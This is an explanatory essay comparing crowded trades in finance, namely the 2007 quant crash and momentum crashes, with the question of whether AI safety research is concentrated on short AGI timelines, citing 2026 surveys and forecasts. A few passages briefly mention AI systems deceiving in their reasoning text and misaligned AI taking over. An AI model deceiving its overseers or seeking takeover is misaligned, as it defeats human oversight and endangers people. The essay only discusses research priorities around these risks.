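The strategy usually makes money because some prices move only when a buyer or seller is in a hurry. It takes the other side of those trades and gains when the price moves back. It loses when prices keep moving in the same direction from one day to the next, as they may when someone sells a large portfolio over several days. Khandani and Lo could therefore use its losses to look for large-scale selling they couldn't observe directly.

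In the basic version, which Khandani and Lo treat as having no extra borrowing, each $100 million of the fund's own money supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short positions. They also simulated an "8:1" version, in which the same $100 million supports $400 million on each side, so every gain or loss is four times as large.

Khandani and Lo chose leverage of 8:1 because the strategy had become less profitable. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.15 percent in 2006, while far more money went into funds of this kind. To earn the 1998 return in 2006, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 8:1. This calculation doesn't show what any particular fund borrowed, but Khandani and Lo say that ratios between 4:1 and 10:1 were quite common. If so, crowding had helped set up the sudden losses by gradually lowering returns, which funds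 made up for with borrowed money.

| Day in August 2007 | Return without extra borrowing | Return at 8:1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum for the week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of only 0.52 percent in 2006, so even the losses without extra borrowing were extremely large by its standards. Yet its result for the whole week looked normal. There was little sign of trouble in the wider stock market either, as the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on Tuesday and Wednesday and did not fall sharply until Thursday.

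### Holding on and selling out

A fund's outcome depended heavily on what it did before Friday. The simulated returns imply the following results for a fund that began the week with $100 million of its own and followed the 8:1 strategy, with $400 million long and $400 million short.

| What the fund did | Its own money on Friday evening |
| --- | --- |
| Kept its positions the same size all week | $98.3 million |
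| Adjusted them every day to stay at 8:1 | $94.5 million |
| Halved them on Thursday evening | $86.4 million |
| Closed them on Thursday evening | $74.6 million |

All four funds followed the same strategy at the same prices. The one that kept its positions did best, but it needed a lender that would accept higher leverage. By Thursday evening its capital had shrunk to $74.6 million while it still held $800 million of positions, so its leverage had risen from 8:1 to nearly 11:1. A lender that insisted on 8:1 would have made it sell about a quarter of its positions just before the rebound.

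Khandani and Lo believe that many managers cut their positions on Wednesday and Thursday, some by choice and some because they had passed their lenders' limits. This was prudent for each fund, but they argue that so many funds doing it at once caused much of Thursday's loss.

Investors with money to spare could profit from this. In their second paper, which uses the 1,500 companies in a broader S&P index, Khandani and Lo calculate that positions based on the strategy's signals from Wednesday would have earned 8.2 percent over five days without extra borrowing, and those based on Thursday's signals would have earned 9.0 percent.

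### What the evidence for a forced sale consists of

The daily returns above were calculated from real share prices. Khandani and Lo repeatedly say that the forced sale is an inference, because they had no access to the records of any fund or lender.

There were several reasons to suspect that a quant fund was liquidating its positions. The strategy loses money when prices trend, and nothing in the news seemed large enough to make thousands of stocks do so on Tuesday. The seller was probably not an ordinary investor getting out of shares, since the market as a whole was rising. Losses were worst where quant funds were likely to be most active. The strategy made money on each of the three bad days in the smallest tenth of companies, whose shares are too hard to trade in bulk, but lost 9.3 percent in total in a group of somewhat larger companies.

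The rebound on Friday is the strongest evidence that the sellers had only needed cash. If investors had learned something bad about the companies that quants owned, prices should have stayed low.

A year later, Khandani and Lo looked at records of individual trades. They ranked stocks by five standard measures, such as the value of a company's assets relative to its share price. They then checked for unusually heavy trading in the stocks at the top and bottom of the rankings, which a quant fund would be most likely to own or short. The rankings explained more than 10 percent of the differences in trading between stocks in early August, but had never explained as much as 5 percent before July. The records therefore show heavy trading in these stocks, but not who was trading or why.

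Khandani and Lo used portfolios simulated at five-minute intervals to date two waves of selling. The first began at 10:45 a.m. on 1 August and ended at about 11:30. The second was longer, starting when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasting until about 1 p.m. This second wave is not visible in the daily figures in the table above, which show a small gain for Monday, but the five-minute version of the strategy lost money that day.

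Khandani and Lo also tried to work out what positions the sellers held. They think that in both waves the portfolios had bought shares in companies that looked cheap relative to their assets and shorted companies whose earnings had recently grown unusually fast. On the other three measures, however, the portfolio they infer for 1 August is the reverse of the one for 6 August. If these inferences are right, there may have been more than one seller.

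The worst losses came on Wednesday and Thursday, after both waves. By most of the five measures, trading in the quants' favourite stocks was no heavier on those days than earlier in the week, so heavier selling does not fully explain why prices moved so much further. Khandani and Lo suspect that there were fewer buyers. Some hedge funds make money by standing ready to buy from hurried sellers and sell to hurried buyers, but unlike official market makers they can stop at any time. The five-minute strategy, which imitates this business, made an average of about 0.05 percent on each round of trades on 1 August, but lost an average of 0.01 percent on 6 August and 0.19 percent on 8 August. Funds with losses like these had good reason to withdraw, and each withdrawal would have made prices more sensitive to the remaining selling.

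Nobody has publicly identified the original seller. Khandani and Lo first suggested that a fund or bank had lost money on mortgages and sold its shares because they were easiest to sell. Their later paper adds the possibility that several quant managers separately decided to reduce their borrowing without realising how many others held the same stocks. That would mean the first sales were not necessarily forced, and it would also undermine Kyle and colleagues' estimate.

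In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By 2008, the pair had come to think that even the people directly involved might not have known everything that had happened.

### Why similar positions were not enough

The same stock strategy came through the 1998 crisis almost unharmed. On 21 August 1998, when LTCM lost $550 million, the version without extra borrowing gained 1.04 percent. Its worst day that month was a loss of 1.62 percent on 31 August, and it gained 6.59 percent the next day. Funds that traded this way in 1998 presumably also held similar stocks, so similarity alone cannot explain the losses in 2007.

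Khandani and Lo suggest three differences between 1998 and 2007 that may all have mattered. In 1998, fewer firms traded both bonds and stocks, so heavy losses on bonds did not lead firms to sell stocks. Less money was in the strategy, so a quick sale would have moved prices less. Funds probably also borrowed less, which would have let them keep their positions through a bad week.

The first thing the two crises shared was a shock that reached many holders at once. For LTCM and its imitators in 1998, the shock was Russia's default and the flight to quality. For the quants in 2007, it was probably the trouble in the mortgage market, but that link is an inference, whereas the effect of Russia's default is well documented.

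The large losses also depended on holders being unable to wait for prices to recover. LTCM's debts were enormous, and a quant fund with 8:1 leverage could lose a quarter of its money in three days. Borrowing made losses larger and deadlines shorter, but holders without margin calls could also be under pressure to sell. The British bank that sold in 1998 had impatient managers, and other hedge funds had investors who could withdraw their money.

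Finally, the large losses required a shortage of buyers. LTCM held more than a tenth of all open contracts in a few futures markets, and during the crisis some dealers stopped answering their phones. The quants, by contrast, owned heavily traded shares that any one of them could probably have sold without much trouble in an ordinary week. Those shares became hard to sell because so many funds were selling the same ones and some of the usual buyers had left.

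The two crises differed most in how long holders had to wait for prices to recover. Most of the quants' losses reversed in a single day. The price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell did not close until the spring of 2001, more than two years after LTCM lost control of its portfolio. An investor in a fire sale can be quite sure that prices will recover without knowing whether to arrange credit for a week or for several years.

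## Are momentum crashes caused by crowding?

Many investors follow the momentum strategy of buying recent winners and shorting recent losers, which is unanchored in Stein's sense. In American stocks, the strategy has twice lost more than two thirds of its money within two months. Most of the larger loss would probably have occurred even if only one investor had been following the strategy, though crowding is an obvious possible cause of such crashes.

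### The portfolio and its worst months

Daniel and Moskowitz (2014), in *Momentum Crashes*, studied American stocks from January 1927 to March 2013. At the end of each month, they ranked companies by their returns over the previous year, leaving out the most recent month because stocks that do well in one month tend to do worse in the next. The top tenth are the "winners" and the bottom tenth the "losers". The strategy buys the winners, shorts an equal value of the losers, and ranks the stocks again a month later.

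Over the whole period, the winners earned an average of 15.3 percent a year more than a risk-free investment, and the losers earned 2.5 percent less than one. The strategy therefore made an average of about 18 percent a year before trading costs, but it sometimes lost heavily.

| Period | Whole market | Past winners | Past losers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July and August 1932 | +82% | +32% | +232% |
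| March to May 2009 | +26% | +8% | +163% |

The strategy lost 61 percent in July 1932 and 74 percent in August. An investor who started with $100, and resized both sides of the portfolio at the end of July to match the money left, would have had about $10 at the end of August. The winners rose in both crashes, so the losses came from the short positions. The losers, which the strategy had bet against, more than doubled, and Daniel and Moskowitz describe them as "crashing up".

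The market rose in each of momentum's 15 worst months, and it had fallen over the two years before 14 of them. Losses in these crashes also build up over several months, rather than within a week as quant funds' losses did in August 2007.

### Why past losers rebound so sharply

A stock's beta is the percentage by which it tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent. After a year of falling prices, the stocks that have fallen furthest mostly have high betas, while those that have held up best tend to have low ones. A momentum investor therefore bets against the stocks that will gain most if the market recovers. Daniel and Moskowitz found that after large market falls, the losers' beta could rise above 3 and the winners' could drop below 0.5. With those betas, a 10 percent rise in the market lifts the losers by 30 percent and the winners by 5 percent, so the strategy loses 25 percent.

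Debt can make the losers even more sensitive to good news. In March 2009, the losers were down 84 percent from their peaks on average, and they included Citigroup, Ford and General Motors. Suppose a company has assets worth $105 million and owes $100 million, which leaves $5 million for its shareholders. If the assets gain 10 percent, the shareholders gain $10.5 million, but if the assets lose 10 percent, the shareholders lose only $5 million, because they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. A call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price, has the same lopsided payoff. Anyone who shorts such a share can gain only a little if the company does worse but can lose a lot if it recovers.

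The strategy's returns show this pattern. When the market had fallen over the previous two years, the strategy gained about 7 percent for every 10 percent the market fell in a month, but lost about 15 percent for every 10 percent the market rose. At other times, the strategy was not reliably more sensitive to market rises than to falls.

Daniel and Moskowitz could partly forecast the crashes, because investors can see beforehand that the market has fallen and that prices are swinging widely. They tested a version of the strategy that takes smaller positions when its expected return is low or its risk is high. This roughly doubled its return per unit of risk, without their needing to know how many other people were trading momentum. A simpler precaution, hedging the strategy's market exposure using betas from the previous two months, would not have protected an investor from the 1930s crash,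 because the losers' betas rose as the market recovered.

Company debt cannot be the whole explanation, because Daniel and Moskowitz found the same lopsided pattern in commodities, which have no shareholders or debts, and weaker signs of it in currencies. They also considered whether investors were being paid to bear the risk of crashes or of volatile markets, but concluded that none of their explanations fully accounted for the results. They tentatively suggest that frightened investors concentrate on possible losses and ignore how likely those losses are. So we know more about when momentum crashes happen than about why the losers become so sensitive to a recovery.

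None of this requires crowding. An investor who held this portfolio in July 1932 would have been short the shares most exposed to a recovery, even if nobody else had been trading on momentum.

### The evidence for crowding

Momentum traders are hard to count because nobody has complete records of their short positions and borrowing. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, looked for signs of them in share prices instead. If many traders buy the same winners and short the same losers, the stocks in each group should move together more than their businesses would explain.

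Each month, Lou and Polk measured how closely each winner's weekly returns had followed those of the other winners over the past year. They first removed movements shared with the stock's industry, the whole market, or companies of similar size and valuation. They did the same for the losers and averaged the two results to get "comomentum". It averaged 0.09 in the main sample, which starts in 1965, and ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. Comomentum tended to be higher after the momentum strategy had done well and when hedge funds managed more money, which suggests that it reflects some momentum trading.

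Lou and Polk then compared the 20 percent of months with the highest comomentum to the 20 percent with the lowest. The strategy earned 12.7 percent less over the next year after high comomentum than after low comomentum, and another 13 percent less the year after. Winners and losers had moved unusually far apart during the ranking year, and the extra gap closed over those two years. This fits Stein's model, in which momentum traders can push prices too far. In the first three months after high comomentum, the strategy also lost more than 1 percent on 22.5 percent of days, compared with 8.4 percent after low comomentum.

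Other results make it more likely that professional traders were responsible. The fall in returns was larger among stocks with high institutional ownership. Comomentum did not predict momentum returns between 1927 and 1964, when institutions held less than 5 percent of shares for most of the period. Lou and Polk also tested a value strategy, which buys stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounts. This strategy has a rough anchor, because the stocks look less cheap as traders buy them. Its later returns were higher when value stocks had moved together more than usual.

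Lou and Polk's result also adds to Daniel and Moskowitz's. Over the two years after ranking, the strategy earned 1.07 percent a month less following high comomentum. The difference was still 0.82 percent after Lou and Polk adjusted for Daniel and Moskowitz's measure of market panic, and it hardly changed when they left out 2008 and 2009. But it shrank to 0.61 percent when they adjusted for market volatility, so comomentum may partly reflect volatility instead of crowding.

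The lack of any effect before 1965 supports Lou and Polk's interpretation, but it also counts against crowding as the cause of the largest crash, in 1932. Crowding could still have caused it, because a crowd need not consist of modern institutions. Chabot, Ghysels and Jagannathan (2014), in *Momentum Trading, Return Chasing, and Predictable Crashes*, collected prices for 1,808 stocks traded in London and found momentum crashes between 1867 and 1907. There were no hedge funds then, but ordinary investors could easily borrow and sell short. Crashes were more likely when momentum had recently done well and when interest rates were low, so investors would have found it easier to fund the strategy.

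Chabot and colleagues do not observe investors' holdings, so their evidence for a crowd is indirect. But they offer a reason a crowd might stay in a strategy they know is dangerous. Fund managers compete for clients who chase recent returns, and they earn fees on the money these clients bring. In simulations of modern funds, managers who switched to cash when a crash was likely earned less on average than those who stayed.

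### Can an unexpected crowd cause a crash?

Lou and Polk's main result is about poor returns over two years, whereas a momentum crash can lose most of an investment in two months. In *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*, Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2020) ask whether unexpected entry by other momentum investors could cause such a loss. Their model extends Stein's unanchored case. In it, informed investors know how much more the winners are worth than the losers, momentum investors try to infer this from prices, and a third group trades against any price move.

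Suppose the true difference in value is 9 percent. Momentum investors expect each group to have a third of the money, and they trade as if this were certain. If informed investors do have a third, and momentum investors have a share k, the difference in price between winners and losers, in percent, is

2 / (2/3 − k).

When k is one third, its expected value, the price difference is 6 percent, and momentum investors gain the remaining 3 percent. When k is one half, the price difference is 12 percent, and they lose 3 percent. When k is 60 percent, the price difference is 30 percent, and they lose 21 percent. The price difference grows without limit as k approaches two thirds. Unexpected entry can therefore cause rare but very large losses in a strategy that usually makes money.

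Momentum investors fall into this trap only if they trust extreme prices too much. A 30 percent difference is much more likely to come from an unexpectedly large crowd than from extraordinary news, so a careful investor would trust extreme prices less. Barroso and colleagues simulated 100,000 markets in which momentum investors made the correct allowance for this at every price. Crowding caused no crashes in these markets, even though nobody could see how large the crowd was.

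They used quarterly reports from 1980 to 2015, in which large American institutions list their holdings, to find out which version is closer to reality. They counted an institution as a momentum investor if it had shifted its portfolio towards recent winners for four quarters in a row. They measured the crowd by the number of these institutions, the money they managed and the amount they traded.

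Barroso and colleagues found that more crowding predicted lower average momentum returns, in line with Lou and Polk, but did not predict crashes. Of their 36 comparisons between crowding and the volatility or lopsidedness of later returns, only one reliably linked crowding to greater crash risk, while nine linked it to lower risk. Momentum's own recent volatility predicted crashes well. Institutions seem to have moved away from momentum when it became dangerous, including before the crash of 2009.

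These results are evidence against the version of the model in which crowding causes crashes. They are weaker evidence for the version with careful investors, which predicts no link between crowding and crashes, because a poor measure of crowding would also show no link. The measure has some value, since it predicted average returns, but it has two serious weaknesses. The reports leave out short positions, where the losses in a momentum crash arise. Also, about 10 percent of institutions qualified as momentum investors in a typical quarter, but 6.25 percent would qualify by chance if they traded without regard to past returns, so many of those that qualified may not have been following momentum.

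Barroso and colleagues also did not test forced selling. They cite Brown, Howard and Lundblad, who found that concentrated positions worsen extreme losses when markets are already in distress, so crowding may deepen a crash even if it cannot start one.

### How much each account explains

In July and August 1932, the losers rose 2.8 times as much as the market and the winners 0.4 times as much. These ratios are close to the betas that Daniel and Moskowitz found after large market falls, so by this rough calculation the market's rebound accounts for most of that crash without crowding.

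The crash of 2009 is harder to explain this way, because the losers rose more than six times as much as the market. Daniel and Moskowitz found that the losers' beta sometimes reached 4 or 5, but even a beta of 5 would not account for the whole rise. The companies' heavy debts could explain the rest, as could short sellers rushing to buy shares back. None of these studies separates these two explanations.

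The studies disagree on whether momentum was crowded at the time. Comomentum rose in 2008, which Lou and Polk attribute to investors who sold bank shares after bad news, some because they had reached their risk limits. Barroso and colleagues count only institutions that consistently followed past returns, and found that these institutions retreated from momentum. They also cite Baltzer, Jank and Smajlbegovic, who found that in Germany, institutions' sales of losers peaked just before the crash.

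The rebound account explains when crashes happen and probably explains most of the damage in 1932. Crowding better explains the lower average returns, which Lou and Polk found, as did Barroso and colleagues. Crowding may also have made bad days more frequent and the 2009 crash worse, but there is little reason to think it was the main cause of that crash or the one in 1932.

### Popular bets that fail

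A large loss on a popular position does not show that its popularity caused the loss. One test is whether somebody who held the position alone would also have lost money. A lone momentum investor would still have lost heavily in 1932, but in the earlier example of two funds that owned the same bond, fund B lost money only because fund A had to sell.

The question of whether crowding causes failure also applies to research. Suppose most of a field works on detecting deception in the text that AI systems write while they reason, and developers then switch to systems that reason without writing anything down. The work would lose much of its value whether 5 people or 500 had done it. Crowding would not have caused the method to fail, but it would have made the failure more damaging, because more years of work went into the method and fewer people were developing an alternative.

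A different field might fail because it is popular. If hundreds of teams adjust their methods to do well on the same public test, a high score may no longer show that a method works elsewhere. The test might have remained useful if only a few teams had used it.

A research direction may fail only once, and one failure is usually not enough to tell these cases apart. The cause of momentum crashes is still in dispute, even though Lou and Polk could compare the same strategy in hundreds of more and less crowded months.

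This matters for how people judge a bet on short timelines. If transformative AI arrives later than expected, plans that were useful only for an early arrival will lose their value, however few people worked on them. That would show the forecast was wrong, not that the field was crowded. The field could be crowded even if AI arrives early, because some of the people preparing for that might have done more good elsewhere.

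## Is AI safety research concentrated on short timelines?

AI safety research can be crowded around short timelines only if much of the work depends on AI arriving early. There is far less evidence that it does than that people in the field expect AI to arrive early. Surveys and forecasts record what people expect, but the main counts of researchers and grants do not sort work by the timeline it would help with.

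### What people in the field expect

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders of work on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, its organisers asked attendees when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone actually used it to do those jobs.

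The median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and only 22 percent of respondents gave AGI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Forty-eight respondents also gave a year for a 25 percent chance, and their median was 2030.

Early in 2026, most of these leaders thought AGI within four years was possible but unlikely. Their dates were somewhat later because the definition of AGI included physical work such as construction. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

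The organisers also asked whether various problems should get more or less of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, scored −0.14 on average. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving this problem more resources, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards giving it fewer.

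This suggests that beliefs about timelines affect where people want money to go. But respondents with shorter timelines also tended to see a higher risk of catastrophe, which could explain part of the split. The question was also ambiguous, and one critic pointed out that some people may have imagined dividing a fixed budget while others voted for everything to grow.

The same critic objected that the survey worked like an echo chamber, because the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the group, and then presented their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Another commenter listed five schools of thought that might be missing, including academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI development. An attendee replied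 that about half of them were decently represented.

One of the organisers agreed that the event selected for certain views, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser lacked full data on this.

The complaint about memos was mainly about a different result, the strong support for work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The selection of attendees is a bigger problem for the AGI dates, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That survey asked about a more demanding milestone, the automation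 of all tasks or occupations, and predated more than two years of rapid progress. Even so, some of the gap probably comes from who was surveyed.

A single date also hides how unsure each person is. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, where he forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, but his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He adds that people may talk about short timelines because an early arrival would matter so much, even if they don't think it is the most likely outcome. How much people talk about short timelines is therefore a poor guide to what they believe, let alone what they work on.

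### Counting people and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organisations and estimates how many full-time staff each has working on AI safety. It gives a total of about 1,100 in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar activities. Adding up the technical organisations that were still active in 2025 gives roughly this breakdown:

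| Main area of the organisation | Full-time staff |
| --- | --- |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 |
| Interpretability (how AI systems work internally) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what AI systems can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Everything else | 60 |

None of these categories corresponds to a timeline. A method of testing for dangerous abilities might be useful in 2027 and still useful in 2040. Interpretability could help soon by catching a deceptive model, or much later by contributing to a general theory of how such models work.

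Ord counts foundational research among the activities that produce benefits only after several years, and the list has just 12 people in its two most theoretical categories, about 2 percent of the technical total. This is weak evidence that the field has given up on slow work. But researchers may also have left theory because they thought it was failing, or because they could now run experiments on capable AI systems, and neither reason depends on when AGI will arrive.

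The numbers are also rough. McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. Each organisation has only one category, so all 40 technical staff counted at the AI company Anthropic appear under interpretability. One organisation, Apart Research, appears twice. An academic objected that the list misses many university researchers who work on safety without calling it that, and McAleese agreed that he was really counting people at AI safety organisations. An employee of one policy centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work.

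There is less information about funding. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI. The total does not separate work that assumes transformative AI will arrive early from work that assumes it will arrive late, but it does show how much the field depends on one funder. If a few people there changed their minds about timelines, much of the field could change direction without any researcher copying another.

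Ord thinks that professionals in this field already prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, as a hedge. He sees a risk that they have gone further and are "actively betting on it coming early", but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know about all the work being done. He has seen many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. Oscar Delaney, who has set out arguments for favouring short timelines and for favouring long ones, suggests it could be interesting to analyse how the field divides its effort between timelines.

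Delaney's examples could help classify work by timeline. Policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, work on US government policy can matter on almost any timeline, and training new people helps mostly on medium and long ones. Many cases would still be hard to classify. For example, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, seems aimed at the 2030s, but a graduate could be testing models at an AI company within a year.

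Such a count would also have to separate work that helps only if AI arrives soon from work that helps whenever it arrives. Suppose that, out of 100 researchers, 60 do work that would help whenever AI arrives, 30 do work that would help only if it arrives soon, and 10 do work that needs a long time to pay off. Ninety of them are helping to prepare for an early arrival, but only 30 are betting on one. Without figures like these, nobody can say how large the field's bet is or check Ord's impression.

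### Who listens to whom

There is no count, but some people have described how timelines affected a decision or an estimate. Their accounts show that this happens, but not how common it is.

One researcher works on reprogenetics, here meaning choosing or changing the genes of future children to make them more intelligent. He hopes that such people could solve AI safety problems that nobody has been able to solve. He says funders have told him several times something like "AGI is coming too soon for that to matter." He guesses that they might mean a 90 percent chance of AGI within 20 years, and replies that 90 percent is very different from 40 percent. If his project needs 20 years, it has a 10 percent chance of finishing before AGI in the first case and a 60 percent chance in the second, so its expected value is six times as high in the second.

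This is the most direct evidence that short timelines move funding away from slow work, but it is one person's memory of several conversations about a project far from ordinary AI safety research. Altering children's intelligence is controversial, and a funder who disliked the idea might cite timelines as a more polite reason to refuse.

A second account comes from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Around the start of 2025, she explained why her timelines had become much shorter. Her main reason was first-hand evidence. She had funded difficult tests for AI agents that she expected to last two to three years, and AI systems were on course to master them in about half that time. But she also said she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and to engineers there and at METR, because they had more experience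 with the latest systems.

Cotra also had a reason for doubt, which was that AI agents were still useless in her own life. She could not tell whether this meant that impressive test results would fail to carry over to the real world. She wrote that she was largely deferring to "the consensus in my local social circle" that it did not matter much. Most people in her position would not mention the doubt, so nobody else could take it into account.

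Greenblatt tries to limit this problem. He usually states probabilities somewhat closer to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid what he calls deference cascades. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by some date, and nine colleagues each have evidence pointing to 10 percent. If all nine move halfway towards Ann, to 30 percent, before publishing, a newcomer will see estimates that average 32 percent, although the group's separate judgements averaged 14 percent. Greenblatt admits that he can't fully separate his own view from other people's, since he formed it by talking to them.

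Deference can also make timelines longer. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and two colleagues published the inputs to a simple forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from the estimate that AI makes programmers twice as productive. It assumes that the extra productivity, the amount above 1, doubles at a steady rate until AI makes programmers 20 times as productive. The extra must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

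Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because he was partly deferring to Greenblatt and to his colleague Eli Lifland, who thought progress was slower. That deference moved the date when the model reaches its threshold from November 2027 to May 2028.

Greenblatt appears in both Cotra's and Kokotajlo's accounts, and Kokotajlo used one of Greenblatt's private estimates as part of his evidence on current productivity. Treating the three as independent sources would therefore count some of the same judgements more than once.

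Influence may matter more in the choice of research topics. Transformer describes a small social circle, concentrated around San Francisco and London, whose researchers and funders often know each other well. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. If Hendrycks is right, the crowding in this field has no particular connection to timelines.

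### Did everyone see the same evidence?

AI has progressed very quickly, so people who follow it closely may agree on short timelines simply because they independently reached the same conclusion.

The record of past forecasts supports this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. If AI safety researchers had merely been repeating each other's fears, we would expect outsiders to have been more accurate.

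Much of the evidence was also public. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. The same month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing, among other reasons, new measurements of how long a programming task AI systems can complete. Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* sets out his reasons, which concern large programming tasks whose results are easy to check.

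The biggest change came in November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Five days after METR published its report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They named the METR report as the biggest source of the change.

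These forecasts use different thresholds, so the dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Median or likely date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summit respondents, February 2026 | Automate over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | Take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of progress | 2038 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Be worth more to an AI company than all its human programmers | November 2027 |
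| Halstead, August 2026 | The same | January 2029 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | The same | January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace all of an AI company's human researchers | 2027 |

The forecasters appear to have publicly changed their minds in November because of a result they had not expected, rather than simply copying others. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied.

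But they all relied on the same report. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in speed, or about 0.7, which gives the figure of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used for AI's own effect on the pace of progress. METR's overall estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At the low end, the same calculation shows almost no effect from AI.

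凤凰网 also reports that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but that the public version of the report leaves out the specific evidence. Anyone outside METR and Anthropic who accepts that conclusion has to trust METR's judgement, which makes it hard to separate sharing evidence from deferring to other people.

The acceleration may have other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models had a similar jump in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length. Anthropic's jump may have been the same improvement a year later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but grew less comfortable with that position. He thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause.

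Tadepalli's second objection is to an assumption that he believes the AI safety community shares with the AI Futures Project. He says both treat the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at nearly everything as just another research milestone. People with long timelines usually reject this, because AI companies may lack the data to train AI for other kinds of work. METR's report does not address that step. People who share the assumption will all shorten their timelines when they read the report, even if none of them has been influenced by another's forecast.

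### A second set of data

On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models released since 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

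This appears to confirm METR's report with data from a different company, but METR produced both analyses, and the second covers only 13 models, tested on a single company's code. Loss also measures something narrower than overall ability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time. Most of those gains came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not measure those stages.

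The sudden drop may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. The author, who is also pseudonymous, offers this only as a baseline that other explanations must improve on. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

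METR has tried to explain why the trend in loss bends sharply when two broader indices of AI ability do not. Its hypothesis, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. So OpenAI's data make it more likely that progress has sped up, but do not establish by how much or why.

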